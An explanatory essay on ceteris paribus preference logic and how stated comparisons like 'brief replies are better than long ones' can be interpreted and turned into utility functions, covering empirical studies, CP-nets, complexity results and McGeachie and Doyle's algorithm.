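Van Benthem and colleagues also give a complete set of axioms for finite lists, meaning that every valid inference can be derived from them. Some axioms cover changes to the list. For example, suppose the current reply is polite, and some other polite, brief reply is at least as good and matches it in accuracy. Then some brief reply is at least as good and matches it in both accuracy and politeness. Later work by Seligman and Girard covers part of the logic for infinite lists, but the general case is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

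Van Benthem and colleagues used their precise definition to check von Wright's principles. They found that distribution and amplification are valid, and that asymmetry is valid as long as there is something to compare. Conjunctive expansion holds in one direction only. Their definition doesn't exclude outcomes that fit both descriptions, so "accurate is better than brief" is false for everyone, because a reply that is both accurate and brief would have to be better than itself. "Accurate but long is better than brief but inaccurate" can still be true. They conclude that conjunctive expansion is not a general law of preference. Someone who wants to keep it can adopt Doyle and Wellman's definition, which excludes outcomes that fit both descriptions.

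An explicit list also helps to explain why "brief replies are better than long ones" can be true while "brief replies are better than accurate long ones" is false, even though the first seems to imply the second. The second statement mentions accuracy, so von Wright's approach no longer holds accuracy equal. We then have to compare an inaccurate, brief, polite reply (3) with an accurate, long, polite one (5), and the second statement is false. If we keep accuracy on the list, we compare only accurate replies with each other, and the statement is true.

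### Equal or normal?

Someone who prefers red wine to white will still choose the white if the red is poisoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show how hard it is to say what "ceteris paribus" means. If it means "all else being equal", the preference doesn't apply here because a poisoned glass and a safe one differ in more than colour. If it means "all else being normal", the preference doesn't apply because wine isn't normally poisoned.

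Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two interpretations with someone who prefers red wine to white except with fish. If we count a meal without fish as normal, "red is better than white" is true on the normality reading. On the equality reading, we compare the two wines with the same meal, and red must be better for every meal. The statement is therefore false, because this person prefers white with fish.

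The two readings could also disagree about chatbot replies. If replies are normally accurate and polite, then on the normality reading "brief is better than long" compares only brief and long replies that are both accurate and polite. A user might prefer accurate replies to be brief but inaccurate ones to be long, because a long reply shows more of the reasoning and makes the mistake easier to find. For this user, the statement is true on the normality reading and false on the equality reading.

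If we can list the normal conditions, the normality reading is easy to formalise. We add the conditions to both sides, comparing brief replies with long ones when both are accurate and polite. The equality reading requires the same preference whether or not the conditions hold, so van Benthem and colleagues loosely describe it as a conjunction of normality readings. Usually there are too many normal conditions to list, or we don't know them all. Logicians then need a second ranking of outcomes, from most to least normal, and what a person's statement means depends on what they expect as well as what they want.

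On the equality reading, the user's statement holds for every combination of the other features, so we can apply it even to an unusual reply that nobody had in mind. We can't do that on the normality reading, but it tolerates exceptions. Doyle and Wellman draw a similar contrast with work by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who defined preference by what someone prefers in the most likely worlds. They suggest that his approach better captures preferences that hold by default, and that theirs can express patterns that hold in all contexts.

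### Features that cannot vary separately

Doyle and Wellman give an example with only five kinds of people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Suppose someone says that taller is better and that thinner is better. With all else held equal, these preferences don't imply that the short, fat person ranks last, though we would expect them to. They don't apply to that person at all, because there is nobody thinner of the same height and nobody taller of the same weight.

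Replies have features like this too. A reply with thirty worked examples can't be brief. If we hold the number of examples fixed, "brief is better than long" doesn't apply to that reply, because it has no brief counterpart.

Doyle and Wellman solve this by adding fictitious individuals. If we include a short, trim person, then the tall, trim person is better than the short, trim one because of height, and the short, trim person is better than the short, fat one because of weight. By transitivity, the tall, trim person is better than the short, fat one. But we then have to assume that the speaker's preferences extend to people who don't exist. Doyle and Wellman also say in the same paper that we shouldn't demand comparisons between outcomes the speaker knows are impossible, and they define a restricted version of their comparison that excludes such outcomes.

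A representation function could instead be based on similarity. When someone says that medium height is better than short, we could compare the short, fat person with the most similar person of medium height, presumably the trim one. This needs no fictitious people, but weight varies along with height, so we can't tell which of the two explains the preference. For the reply with thirty examples, the most similar brief reply might have three, and a user who chose between them would be judging the examples as much as the length.

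### Different lists, different verdicts

Different lists of features can describe the same outcomes. Suppose a reply has 100 or 200 words and contains 5 or 10 facts per 100 words. The user gives it 1 point for each fact and takes off 1 point for every 50 words.

| Length | Facts per 100 words | Total facts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 words | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 200 words | 5 | 10 | 6 |
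| 200 words | 10 | 20 | 16 |

If we describe replies by length and total facts, "brief is better than long" is true, because in the only pair with the same number of facts, the brief reply scores 8 points and the long one scores 6. If we describe them by length and density, the statement is false, because the long reply scores higher at both densities, by 6 to 3 and by 16 to 8. Either description is enough to identify each of the four replies, and the user's utility function is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from what we hold equal.

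The poisoned wine raises the same problem. Suppose someone has poisoned the red bottle but not the white one. If we hold fixed whether the drinker swallows poison, the preference for red wine survives, because we never compare a poisoned glass with a safe one. If we hold fixed which bottles contain poison, we have to compare drinking poisoned red wine with drinking safe white wine, and the preference fails. Both are natural ways to keep "everything else" the same.

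Sometimes the situation determines what to hold fixed. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Van Benthem and colleagues express this in their logic by putting the other players' strategies on the list of things held fixed. That choice isn't arbitrary, because the strategies are part of the game's definition.

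Most everyday statements have no such definition. Hansson says that the context determines which aspects are under consideration, and that the alternatives should settle only those. This fits his discussion of tables, but in the example of the facts, the context might not show whether the user was thinking of the total or the density. Doyle and Wellman leave the choice to whoever specifies the contextual equivalence. The notation of van Benthem and colleagues doesn't determine what to hold equal either, but anyone who uses it must list those things, so two people who disagree about "brief is better than long" can check whether their lists match.

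### Why the comparisons need not be transitive

Doyle and Wellman assume that the ranking of outcomes is transitive, but they prove that ceteris paribus comparisons between descriptions need not be. Their proof uses a description that fits no outcome. Since there are no outcomes to compare, this description is at least as good as every other, and every other is at least as good as it. So a description of a bad outcome is at least as good as the impossible description, which is at least as good as a description of a good outcome, but the description of the bad outcome is not at least as good as that of the good one.

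We could dismiss this as a technicality and require every comparison to involve at least one pair of outcomes. But transitivity can fail even then. Suppose that the answer to a maths question can contain code, a formula, and an explanation of whichever of these it contains. An explanation can't appear by itself, because it would have nothing to explain. That leaves seven possible answers, which one user ranks as follows, from best to worst:

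1. code, formula and explanation
2. code and explanation
3. code and formula
4. formula and explanation
5. formula only
6. code only
7. none of the three

For this user, code is better than an explanation, because the only pair to compare is code with a formula (3rd) and an explanation with a formula (4th). An explanation is also better than a formula, because the only pair is an explanation with code (2nd) and a formula with code (3rd). But code is not better than a formula, because it ranks above a formula when both come with an explanation (2nd and 4th) and below it when each appears alone (6th and 5th).

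Transitivity fails here because no answer contains only an explanation. If one did, the first preference would rank code alone above it, and the second would rank it above a formula alone, so code alone would have to rank above a formula alone. In the original running example, every combination of features exists, so "accurate is better than brief" and "brief is better than polite" together imply "accurate is better than polite". Doyle and Wellman report several results of this kind for features that can vary independently. Fictitious outcomes would restore transitivity here too, if the user is willing to judge an explanation that appears alone.

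Van Benthem and colleagues trace failures of transitivity to changes in the list of what is held equal. When we compare code with an explanation, we hold the formula equal, but when we compare code with a formula, we hold the explanation equal. If the list stays the same throughout, they say, transitivity holds as long as the middle description fits some outcome. This condition is slightly too weak. The middle description has to fit some outcome in every group that contains outcomes fitting each of the other two, because otherwise neither of the first two comparisons constrains that group.

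Anyone building a utility function can avoid the problem by translating each statement into pairs of outcomes before drawing inferences. The user's first two preferences rank code with an explanation above code with a formula, and code with a formula above a formula with an explanation. Each of these combinations is a single outcome, so it follows that code with an explanation ranks above a formula with an explanation, but nothing follows about code alone.

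## Which reading do people intend when they state a preference?

Logicians have mostly defended their readings by argument, for example by showing that the strong reading makes ordinary preferences contradict each other, but such arguments don't establish what speakers mean. *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics* (da Silva Neves and Kaci, 2009) reported the first empirical comparison of the strong, optimistic, pessimistic and ceteris paribus readings.

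### An experiment with menus

The participants were thirty first-year psychology students in Toulouse, all native French speakers with no training in logic. They imagined choosing a meal in a restaurant. Each menu had fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake, which makes eight menus, just as the running example has eight replies. The students ranked the menus, then compared all 28 pairs of menus and the three pairs of single items, such as white wine and red wine. They could also call two options equal or incomparable, but the researchers discarded those answers.

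The researchers used each student's choices to infer between three and seven general preferences, such as "meat is better than fish" or "with red wine, meat is better than fish". They then turned these preferences back into rankings of the menus, using one algorithm for each reading, and measured how far each ranking was from the student's own. For the student's favourite menu, the distance is the number of menus the algorithm ranks above it.

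| Reading | Students whose preferences came out contradictory | Average distance, favourite menu | Average distance, all menus (19 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus | 36.6% | 1.50 | 2.44 |
| Strong | 10% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| Optimistic | 0% | 0.55 | 2.53 |

Da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are psychologically more plausible than the strong and ceteris paribus readings. For the favourite menu, the pessimistic reading did significantly better than the strong one, and the strong one did significantly better than ceteris paribus. The difference between the optimistic and pessimistic readings was not significant.

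These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The optimistic and pessimistic readings are so easy to satisfy that we would expect few contradictions whatever the students meant. The figures for the other two readings are also hard to reconcile. By the researchers' definitions, a ranking that satisfies a statement on the strong reading also satisfies it on the ceteris paribus reading, which checks only some of the same pairs. So if a student's preferences are contradictory on the ceteris paribus reading, they must be contradictory on the strong reading too. Yet the table implies that 11 students had contradictory preferences on the ceteris paribus reading and only three did on the strong reading. The researchers don't explain this, so the 36.6% shouldn't count against the ceteris paribus reading.

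The last column shows the opposite pattern from the rest of the table. Over all the menus, the ceteris paribus and strong readings came slightly closer to the students' rankings, and the difference between strong and pessimistic was significant. Da Silva Neves and Kaci say that this broadly confirms their other results, but by their own criterion, a smaller distance means a better fit. No reading fit well here, given that two random orderings of eight menus would differ by 2.6 places on average.

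The trouble comes partly from the many ties the algorithms produce. Suppose the user in the running example says that accurate is better than inaccurate, brief better than long, and polite better than rude. The optimistic algorithm ranks every reply as high as the statements allow, so the accurate, brief, polite reply comes first and the other seven tie for second. The ceteris paribus algorithm sorts the replies into four grades, according to how many of the three preferred qualities they have. Both identify the user's favourite. But if we count each grade as one place, the optimistic ranking is 2.6 places from the user's own on average and the ceteris paribus ranking is 2.0. An algorithm can therefore predict favourites well while barely distinguishing between the other options.

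A more basic limit is that the researchers didn't ask anyone what a sentence meant. They inferred the general preferences from choices between menus, but deciding whether "meat is better than fish" agrees with those choices already requires a reading of the sentence. The three questions about single items could have provided a more direct test, by showing whether a student who chose meat over fish also preferred meat in all four pairs of otherwise identical menus or only when the wine was red. The researchers had the data for this comparison but don't report it. Food and wine may also favour readings that tolerate exceptions, because people often want a different wine with fish.

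### Wordings that point to a reading

Speakers sometimes show which reading they intend by how they phrase a preference. Kaci, Patel and Prince (2014), in *From NL Preference Expressions to Comparative Preference Statements*, proposed a method for turning everyday expressions of preference into formal comparisons with a reading attached. Patel (2016), in *Preference Handling in Decision-Making Problems*, a doctoral thesis, describes the method in detail and gives these examples about choosing a university:

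| Wording | Suggested reading | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| "I definitely want to be in London" | strong | an emphatic adverb with a verb such as "want" |
| "at equivalent rank, I prefer London universities over Paris universities" | ceteris paribus | the speaker names what to hold equal |
| "I would go for a London university any day" | optimistic | a verb of commitment to the preferred option |
| "It will certainly not be a Paris university" | pessimistic | a negation |

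Only the wording about equal rank makes its reading almost explicit. Someone could say "I definitely want to be in London" and still choose an excellent university in Paris over a poor one in London, because "definitely" may only express how keen they are. The optimistic example seems just as emphatic as the strong one. The researchers matched wordings to readings by their own judgement and didn't check them against speakers' later choices.

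One study began with 71 written dialogues in French, in which people asked an operator to search the Paris yellow pages. It found 206 expressions of preference in them, but no wordings that clearly called for any reading except the strong one. One caller wanted an exotic restaurant in the west of Paris, with food that was not too spicy. The operator offered four restaurants, and the caller picked a Hungarian one before noticing that it wasn't in the west. They settled on a Russian one that was. Patel shows that the caller's preferences contradict each other on the strong reading, while the ceteris paribus, optimistic and pessimistic readings all rank restaurants like the Russian one first. So this caller probably didn't intend the strong reading, but we can't tell from the dialogue which of the others they intended.

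The researchers then asked 56 people nine questions about buying a laptop and sorted 535 expressions of preference by form. No form identified a single reading. About half were direct answers or simple statements of need, which Patel associates with either the strong or the ceteris paribus reading. Another third were direct answers to questions about numbers, such as the price, and could fit any reading. The remaining 14% compared options explicitly or attached a condition, which suggested either the optimistic or the pessimistic reading.

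Patel proposes asking a further question, which the researchers didn't do in this test. Suppose a buyer prefers Windows to MacOS, except on a laptop with a small screen. The exception rules out the strong reading. To choose between the optimistic and pessimistic readings, Patel would ask whether a laptop with Chrome OS, which the buyer never mentioned, would also be acceptable. If so, the optimistic reading applies, and otherwise the pessimistic one. The optimistic algorithm ranks unmentioned options as high as possible and the pessimistic one ranks them as low as possible, so the question tests that difference. It doesn't test whether the buyer was comparing the best Windows laptop with the best MacOS laptop, or the worst with the worst.

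### Generic comparisons and averages

"Brief replies are better than long ones" is a generic sentence like "birds fly". It makes a general claim without a word such as "all" or "most". Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that generics allow exceptions, but in no fixed proportion. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only female ducks do, and "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most of them are. So we can't define the truth of "brief is better than long" by the share of pairs that brief replies win. Exceptions also count against the strong reading, as Doyle and Wellman argued, and against the equality version of ceteris paribus.

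Comparative generics seem particularly easy to satisfy. Nickel (2010) argues in *Generic Comparisons* that sentences such as "girls do better than boys in grade school" have relatively weak truth conditions. Nickel explains this by proposing that their underlying structure resembles that of sentences about particular groups, such as "the girls" and "the boys".

How people compare particular groups is easier to test. Scontras, Graff and Goodman, in *Comparing Pluralities*, showed people groups of red and blue dots of various sizes and asked whether the red dots were bigger than the blue ones. In the first experiment, they analysed the answers of 43 people to 32 images, each with five dots of each colour. One theory was that people compare individual dots, so the answer depends on how often a red dot is bigger than a blue one. Another was that they compare average sizes. These theories can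 predict different answers for the same image. In one image, the red dots had sizes 1, 1, 2, 2 and 7, and the blue dots 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The red dots were bigger on average, by 2.6 to 2.2, but of the 25 possible pairs, the red dot was bigger in only 7 and smaller in 12. Across the images, averages predicted people's answers best. In a second experiment, where the groups had different numbers of dots, averages also predicted answers better than totals did.

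This supports something like the expected-value reading, but only indirectly. Size is one measurable quantity, and the participants could see every dot. A user who says brief replies are better has never seen most of the replies in question, and may not have a single scale for averaging their value. Scontras and colleagues also suggest that people might combine the members of a group differently in other contexts.

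Sentences about averages can mislead the listener too. *Generic comparisons*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, repeats a half-serious proposal to stop using generic plurals, as in "men are happier than women", to tell the public about statistical differences. People can use such a sentence to describe a small difference between two groups that overlap almost completely. If a user's remark about brief replies describes a difference of this kind, a developer who applied it to every matched pair would treat a weak tendency as a rule.

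### Better in what respect?

A comparison also needs a standard, which the speaker often leaves unstated. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes a speaker who truthfully calls a boy "quite tall", meaning tall for a five-year-old, although he is much shorter than the average person. "Taller than" needs no comparison group, but many comparatives leave open which measure to use. Dizikes (2012), in *The complexities of cognitive comparisons*, asks whether the Rockies or the Alps are bigger. The Alps are higher, but the Rockies have three times as many peaks above 4,000 metres and stretch about five times as far.

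"Better" is even more open to interpretation than "bigger". A brief reply may be better for someone who needs an answer quickly and worse for someone who wants to learn the subject. The intended reading determines which ranking of single replies we start from, which is a separate question from how to lift that ranking. Differences in reading can also make consistent statements look contradictory. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) considers the sentence "Anne is higher than Bob and Bob is higher than Anne". Listeners would probably infer that Bob climbed past Anne while the speaker was talking, or that he had been smoking, rather than that the speaker had made a logical mistake.

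### What an unmentioned feature implies

Listeners also learn from which features a speaker chooses to mention. Pragmatics, the study of what people communicate beyond the literal meaning of their words, covers this kind of inference. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. The traveller could have called it "the expensive flight" but didn't, so the airline probably matters to them. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 such requests from a game in which one player described preferred flights to another. Their model accounted for why a speaker would choose certain words, and it was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as a description of the chosen flight.

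It is less clear what to infer about a feature the speaker doesn't mention. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) assumes that unmentioned features don't matter, and its model reduces their weight after each remark. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), on how language models handle ambiguous requests, assumes that users will accept any reasonable choice about what they leave unspecified. Lin and colleagues are more cautious, allowing that their traveller may still prefer cheap flights, all else being equal.

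These assumptions lead to different readings of a comparative statement. If the user says "brief is better than long", inferring that only brevity matters gives the strong reading, while inferring that the user assumed equal accuracy and politeness gives the ceteris paribus reading. The first inference would be wrong for the user in the running example, who values accuracy more than brevity, but right for someone who had already checked that all the replies were accurate and polite and was now choosing only by length.

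### Do language models distinguish the readings?

If a language model turns a user's statements into training data, the model's interpretation matters as well as the user's. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show which reading models give to comparative preference sentences. The closest is *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, in which Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (both since superseded), a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking didn't determine an answer, the models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it was the only item in that bundle and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely said that they were making an assumption.

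This resembles the best-against-best comparison of the optimistic reading, but someone who receives a bundle gets everything in it. "A brief reply" is only a partial description, and a user who asks for one gets just one of the many replies that fit it. The results therefore suggest that models fill gaps in preferences without indicating it, but they don't show how models would interpret "brief is better than long".

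Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 older models on generics that make no comparison, such as "dogs have a tail". If we also know that David is a dog, we can reasonably infer that he has a tail, but not with certainty. On inferences of this form, the models correctly accepted the reasonable conclusion 80.5% of the time on average, but correctly denied that it followed deductively only 25% of the time. They may have treated "dogs have a tail" as "all dogs have a tail". A model that did the same with a comparative statement would adopt the strong reading. Alternatively, the models may have confused the two kinds of inference, or just tended to answer yes.

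Other studies test related abilities. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) uses comparisons between named people, which don't require lifting. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), language models read students' descriptions of their preferences and choose between bundles of courses for them. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) finds that language models can effectively translate stated preferences into constraints for a separate optimisation program. Good performance on either of the last two tasks doesn't show how a model would interpret a comparison between two partial descriptions.

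A direct test would need cases in which the readings disagree, and three are enough. We could tell people, or a language model, how three users, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each score four equally common replies, and then ask whether each user thinks brief replies are better than long ones.

| User | Accurate replies (brief, long) | Inaccurate replies (brief, long) | Strong | Ceteris paribus | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Expected-value |
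|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6, 4 | 2, 0 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | 8, 5 | 0, 2 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Cleo | 5, 6 | 4, 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Each reading predicts a different set of three answers. For example, someone who says yes for Ana and no for the other two is using the ceteris paribus reading.

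## How can consistent statements be turned into a utility function?

Suppose a developer has collected several statements like "brief replies are better than long ones" and knows that the user means each one ceteris paribus. Each statement compares many matched pairs of replies, but the developer needs a single number for each reply. Even if the statements are consistent, they usually leave some pairs unranked, and any set of numbers will rank or tie those pairs.

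### Conditional preferences on a graph

Many preferences depend on circumstances. A CP-net, short for "conditional preference network", is a way to record them. To build one, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, follow three steps:

1. List the features of an outcome and the values that each feature can take.
2. For each feature, ask the user which other features could change their preference about it. These are its parents. Draw an arrow from each parent to the feature.
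3. For each combination of the parents' values, ask which value of the feature the user prefers, all else being equal. Record the answers in a table.

Take again the user who wants accurate replies to be brief but inaccurate ones to be long. With only two features, the net has one arrow, from accuracy to length, and three rows:

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | none | accurate over inaccurate |
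| length | the reply is accurate | brief over long |
| length | the reply is inaccurate | long over brief |

The tables stay small as long as each feature has few parents. If each of twenty yes-or-no features has at most two parents, the tables have at most 80 rows in total, even though the features can combine into more than a million outcomes.

If a reply meets a row's condition but has the worse value, we can switch it to the better value and leave everything else unchanged. Boutilier and colleagues call this an improving flip. Only one feature changes, so the ceteris paribus preference applies directly to the replies before and after the flip. By transitivity, if a chain of improving flips leads from one reply to another, the second reply is better.

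We can start with an inaccurate, brief reply. Inaccurate replies should be long, so the first flip lengthens it. The second corrects the mistake. The reply is now accurate and should be brief, so the third shortens it. This chain passes through all four replies and ranks them completely, from best to worst:

1. accurate and brief
2. accurate and long
3. inaccurate and long
4. inaccurate and brief

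Boutilier and colleagues give an example of the same form, in which a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with the fish soup, and red wine with the vegetable soup. They find it somewhat surprising that so little information ranks every dinner. In our example, the second reply is accurate but the wrong length for an accurate reply, and the third is inaccurate but the right length for an inaccurate one. The second still ranks higher because both are long and differ only in accuracy, even though our user never said that accuracy matters more than length. In any CP-net, violating a preference about a parent is worse than violating one about its child, whether or not the user had that priority in mind.

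Without the condition, brief is always better. The accurate, brief reply is still the best, and the inaccurate, long one is now the worst. But the user's statements no longer rank the accurate, long reply against the inaccurate, brief one. The only improving flip from either of them leads to the accurate, brief reply, so no chain connects the two. Two rankings therefore fit the statements, one for each order of this pair. The order matters when a question is too hard to answer both accurately and briefly, because the chatbot then has to choose between these two replies.

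Suppose the user also cares about a third feature, preferring plain text in brief replies and headings in long ones. The CP-net is now a chain from accuracy to length to headings, and it ranks 27 of the 28 pairs of replies, whereas three unconditional preferences would rank only 19. It doesn't rank an accurate, long reply in plain text against an inaccurate, long reply with headings. The first violates the two minor preferences, about length and headings, while the second violates only the major one, about accuracy, and a CP-net doesn't determine which is worse.

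### Why comparing two outcomes can be hard

The best outcome is easy to find. We give each feature without parents its preferred value, then work down the arrows, choosing the best value for each feature given its parents. The same method works when some values are already fixed. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses it to display medical records. The physician's net hides the CT scan by default and shows an X-ray with its regions marked. If a viewer opens part of the scan, the program fixes that choice, works through the net again and shows the plain X-ray.

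If the arrows form no loops, we can also easily find a complete ranking that fits the net. We rank by a feature without parents, then rank the outcomes within each group by the next feature, and so on. This shows that a net without loops is always consistent. But the ranking contains more than the user told us. In the unconditional case, it puts "accurate and long" second if we begin with accuracy, and "inaccurate and brief" second if we begin with length.

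To find out whether the user is committed to a particular comparison, we have to look for a chain of improving flips, and it may take a detour. In the net with headings, an accurate, brief reply with headings is better than an inaccurate, brief one in plain text. These replies differ only in accuracy and headings, but the proof takes four flips:

1. Lengthen the reply, because it is inaccurate.
2. Add headings, because it is now long.
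3. Correct the mistake.
4. Shorten the reply, because it is now accurate.

The reply has to become long and then brief again. A program that corrected the mistake first would arrive at the accurate, brief, plain reply, which is the best of all, so it could make no further improvement. More features can require more detours, and some nets without loops need chains whose length grows exponentially with the number of features.

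The difficulty of the search depends on the shape of the net. For yes-or-no features, and a limited number of parents in the first three cases, the results are:

| Shape of the net | Deciding whether one outcome beats another |
|---|---|
| a tree, with at most one parent for each feature | time grows with the square of the number of features |
| no loops, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows | polynomial time |
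| no loops, and at most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| any shape, including loops | PSPACE-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and the hardest of these are called PSPACE-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proved the last result in the table by relating flips to planning. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and each improving flip is like an action that requires certain conditions and changes one fact. The paper also showed that checking whether a net is consistent is equally hard.

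These are worst cases, and a program can easily search a graph of eight replies. How often people's preferences form loops is also debatable. Goldsmith and colleagues argue that nets without loops can't express even some simple preferences. For example, a diner may prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish, but also meat with red wine and fish with white wine, so the choice of wine depends on the food and the choice of food depends on the wine. Boutilier and colleagues found it difficult to think of natural examples with loops, since a loop makes all its features equally important. They add that one can often merge such features into one, such as "the meal", though this makes the tables larger.

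For nets with loops, a quick partial test may be enough. Rauer, Basu and Honavar describe one in *Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time*. The test drops the arrow from a parent if the conditions users attach to their preferences mention only one value of that parent. Suppose a user says that polite is better than rude if the reply is brief, and that brief is better than long if the reply is rude. Each feature depends on the other, but each condition mentions only one value, so the test drops both arrows. If no loops remain and no two statements about a single feature contradict each other, the set is consistent. The diner's conditions mention both wines and both dishes, so the loop remains, and the test can't confirm that these preferences are consistent, although they are.

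The same difficulty affects the older logics. Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, translate CP-nets into a logic that names what stays equal, much like that of van Benthem and colleagues. Our first net becomes three formulas joined by "and":

- accurate ▷ inaccurate ‖ {brief}
- accurate and brief ▷ accurate and long
- inaccurate and long ▷ inaccurate and brief

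Here ▷ means "is better than", and ‖ {brief} means that both replies are brief or both are long. Bienvenu and colleagues also proved that von Wright's logic is PSPACE-complete. Von Wright's own test for contradictions takes exponential space.

### A less cautious way to fill gaps

Standard inference accepts a comparison only if it holds in every ranking that fits the user's statements. In *Efficient Inference for Expressive Comparative Preference Languages*, Wilson considers this too conservative and too slow. A shopping site that uses it may be left with hundreds of products because nothing clearly beats them.

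Wilson's alternative keeps the same definition of inference but considers fewer rankings. Wilson's later paper, *Importance-based Semantics of Polynomial Comparative Preference Inference* (2012), limits them to rankings in which, in any situation, some small set of features has overriding importance. If two outcomes differ on those features, those features alone decide which ranks higher. If the outcomes match, another small set is compared next, and the choice of set may depend on the values they already share. Wilson finds this psychologically plausible because people often focus on a few features first.

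Letting only one feature take priority at a time settles the remaining pair in the net with headings. Length can't come first, because no fixed order of brief and long fits a user who wants accurate replies to be brief and inaccurate ones to be long. Headings can't come first for a similar reason. That leaves accuracy, so every accurate reply beats every inaccurate one, and the accurate reply in plain text beats the inaccurate one with headings.

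In the unconditional case, however, either accuracy or length could come first. These two orders rank "accurate and long" and "inaccurate and brief" in opposite ways, so Wilson's method also leaves that pair unranked.

The method is fast. With one feature at a time, the running time grows in proportion to the number of statements and the square of the number of features. But the assumption can be wrong. Wilson's later paper gives an example in which three features carry weights of 4, 3 and 2. The first outweighs either of the others, but not both together. Suppose these are a user's weights for accuracy, brevity and politeness. The user can truthfully say, all else being equal:

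- Accurate is better than inaccurate, brief better than long, and polite better than rude.
- Accurate is better than brief.
- Accurate is better than polite.

Length can't be the most important attribute, because the user generally prefers brief replies but gives up brevity for accuracy. Politeness is ruled out for the same reason. Wilson's method therefore puts accuracy first and infers that the user prefers an accurate, long, rude reply (4) to an inaccurate, brief, polite one (5). This user would actually choose (5). Standard inference leaves the pair unranked.

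### From rules to a graph

Wilson's method still doesn't produce numbers. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) provides an algorithm that does, using much the same ceteris paribus interpretation that Doyle had developed with Wellman.

The algorithm first puts the features in a fixed order and translates each statement into rules. We can use accuracy, brevity and politeness, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that `110` is an accurate, brief, rude reply. An asterisk means "don't care". "Brief is better than long" becomes

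`*1* > *0*`

The asterisks must be in the same positions on both sides, and the two replies must have the same values there. The rule therefore stands for the four matched pairs from the running example: `111 > 101`, `110 > 100`, `011 > 001` and `010 > 000`.

More complicated statements need several rules. Suppose a user says that accuracy is better than brevity and politeness combined. On one side are accurate replies that are not both brief and polite. On the other is the inaccurate reply that is both. The translation gives three rules:

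- `110 > 011`
- `101 > 011`
- `100 > 011`

Next, the algorithm builds a graph with a point for each outcome and an arrow from the better outcome to the worse in every pair that fits a rule. If the arrows form a cycle, the statements are inconsistent. Otherwise, one outcome is preferred to another whenever a path leads from the first to the second. Such a path is a chain of improvements in reverse.

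McGeachie and Doyle then give four ways to assign numbers to outcomes using the graph. The simplest gives each outcome the number of steps on the longest path that starts there. These numbers are always consistent with the user's statements. If an arrow leads from x to y, we can go from x to y and then follow y's longest path, so x's longest path is at least one step longer.

In the unconditional case with two features, the accurate, brief reply has arrows to both middle replies, and each of those has an arrow to the inaccurate, long one. The longest paths give:

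| Reply | Utility |
|---|---|
| accurate and brief | 2 |
| accurate and long | 1 |
| inaccurate and brief | 1 |
| inaccurate and long | 0 |

The two middle replies now tie, although the user did not say how they compare. Being unable to rank two replies, or not having ranked them, is different from finding them equally good. In the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean the user would choose each reply half the time. The user in the running example would nearly always prefer the accurate one if the two replies were equally polite.

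The second method counts an outcome's descendants, which are all the outcomes reachable from it along the arrows. This gives scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0, so the tie remains and only the gap at the top changes.

With three unconditional preferences, the longest-path method gives each reply one point for every good quality it has, so the scores are 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The user's statements leave nine pairs unranked. The method ties six of them and orders the other three, favouring the reply with two good qualities over the reply with one. For example, it gives 2 points to an inaccurate, brief, polite reply and 1 to an accurate, long, rude one. The user in the running example prefers the accurate reply, giving it 4 points and the inaccurate one 3.

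### Closing gaps by asking for more

The user can correct this by adding the statement that accuracy is better than brevity and politeness combined. The longest-path scores become 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the accurate, long, rude reply now ranks above the inaccurate, brief, polite one. Two ties remain, each between a brief, rude reply and a long, polite one of the same accuracy. If the user also says that brief is better than polite, the scores become 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which match the utility column in the running example.

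The statements now fully determine the order, but the algorithm's numbers match the user's scores partly by luck, because the longest-path method counts steps and this user's scores happen to be one point apart. If accuracy were worth 40 points instead of 4, the user could make the same five statements and the algorithm would produce the same numbers.

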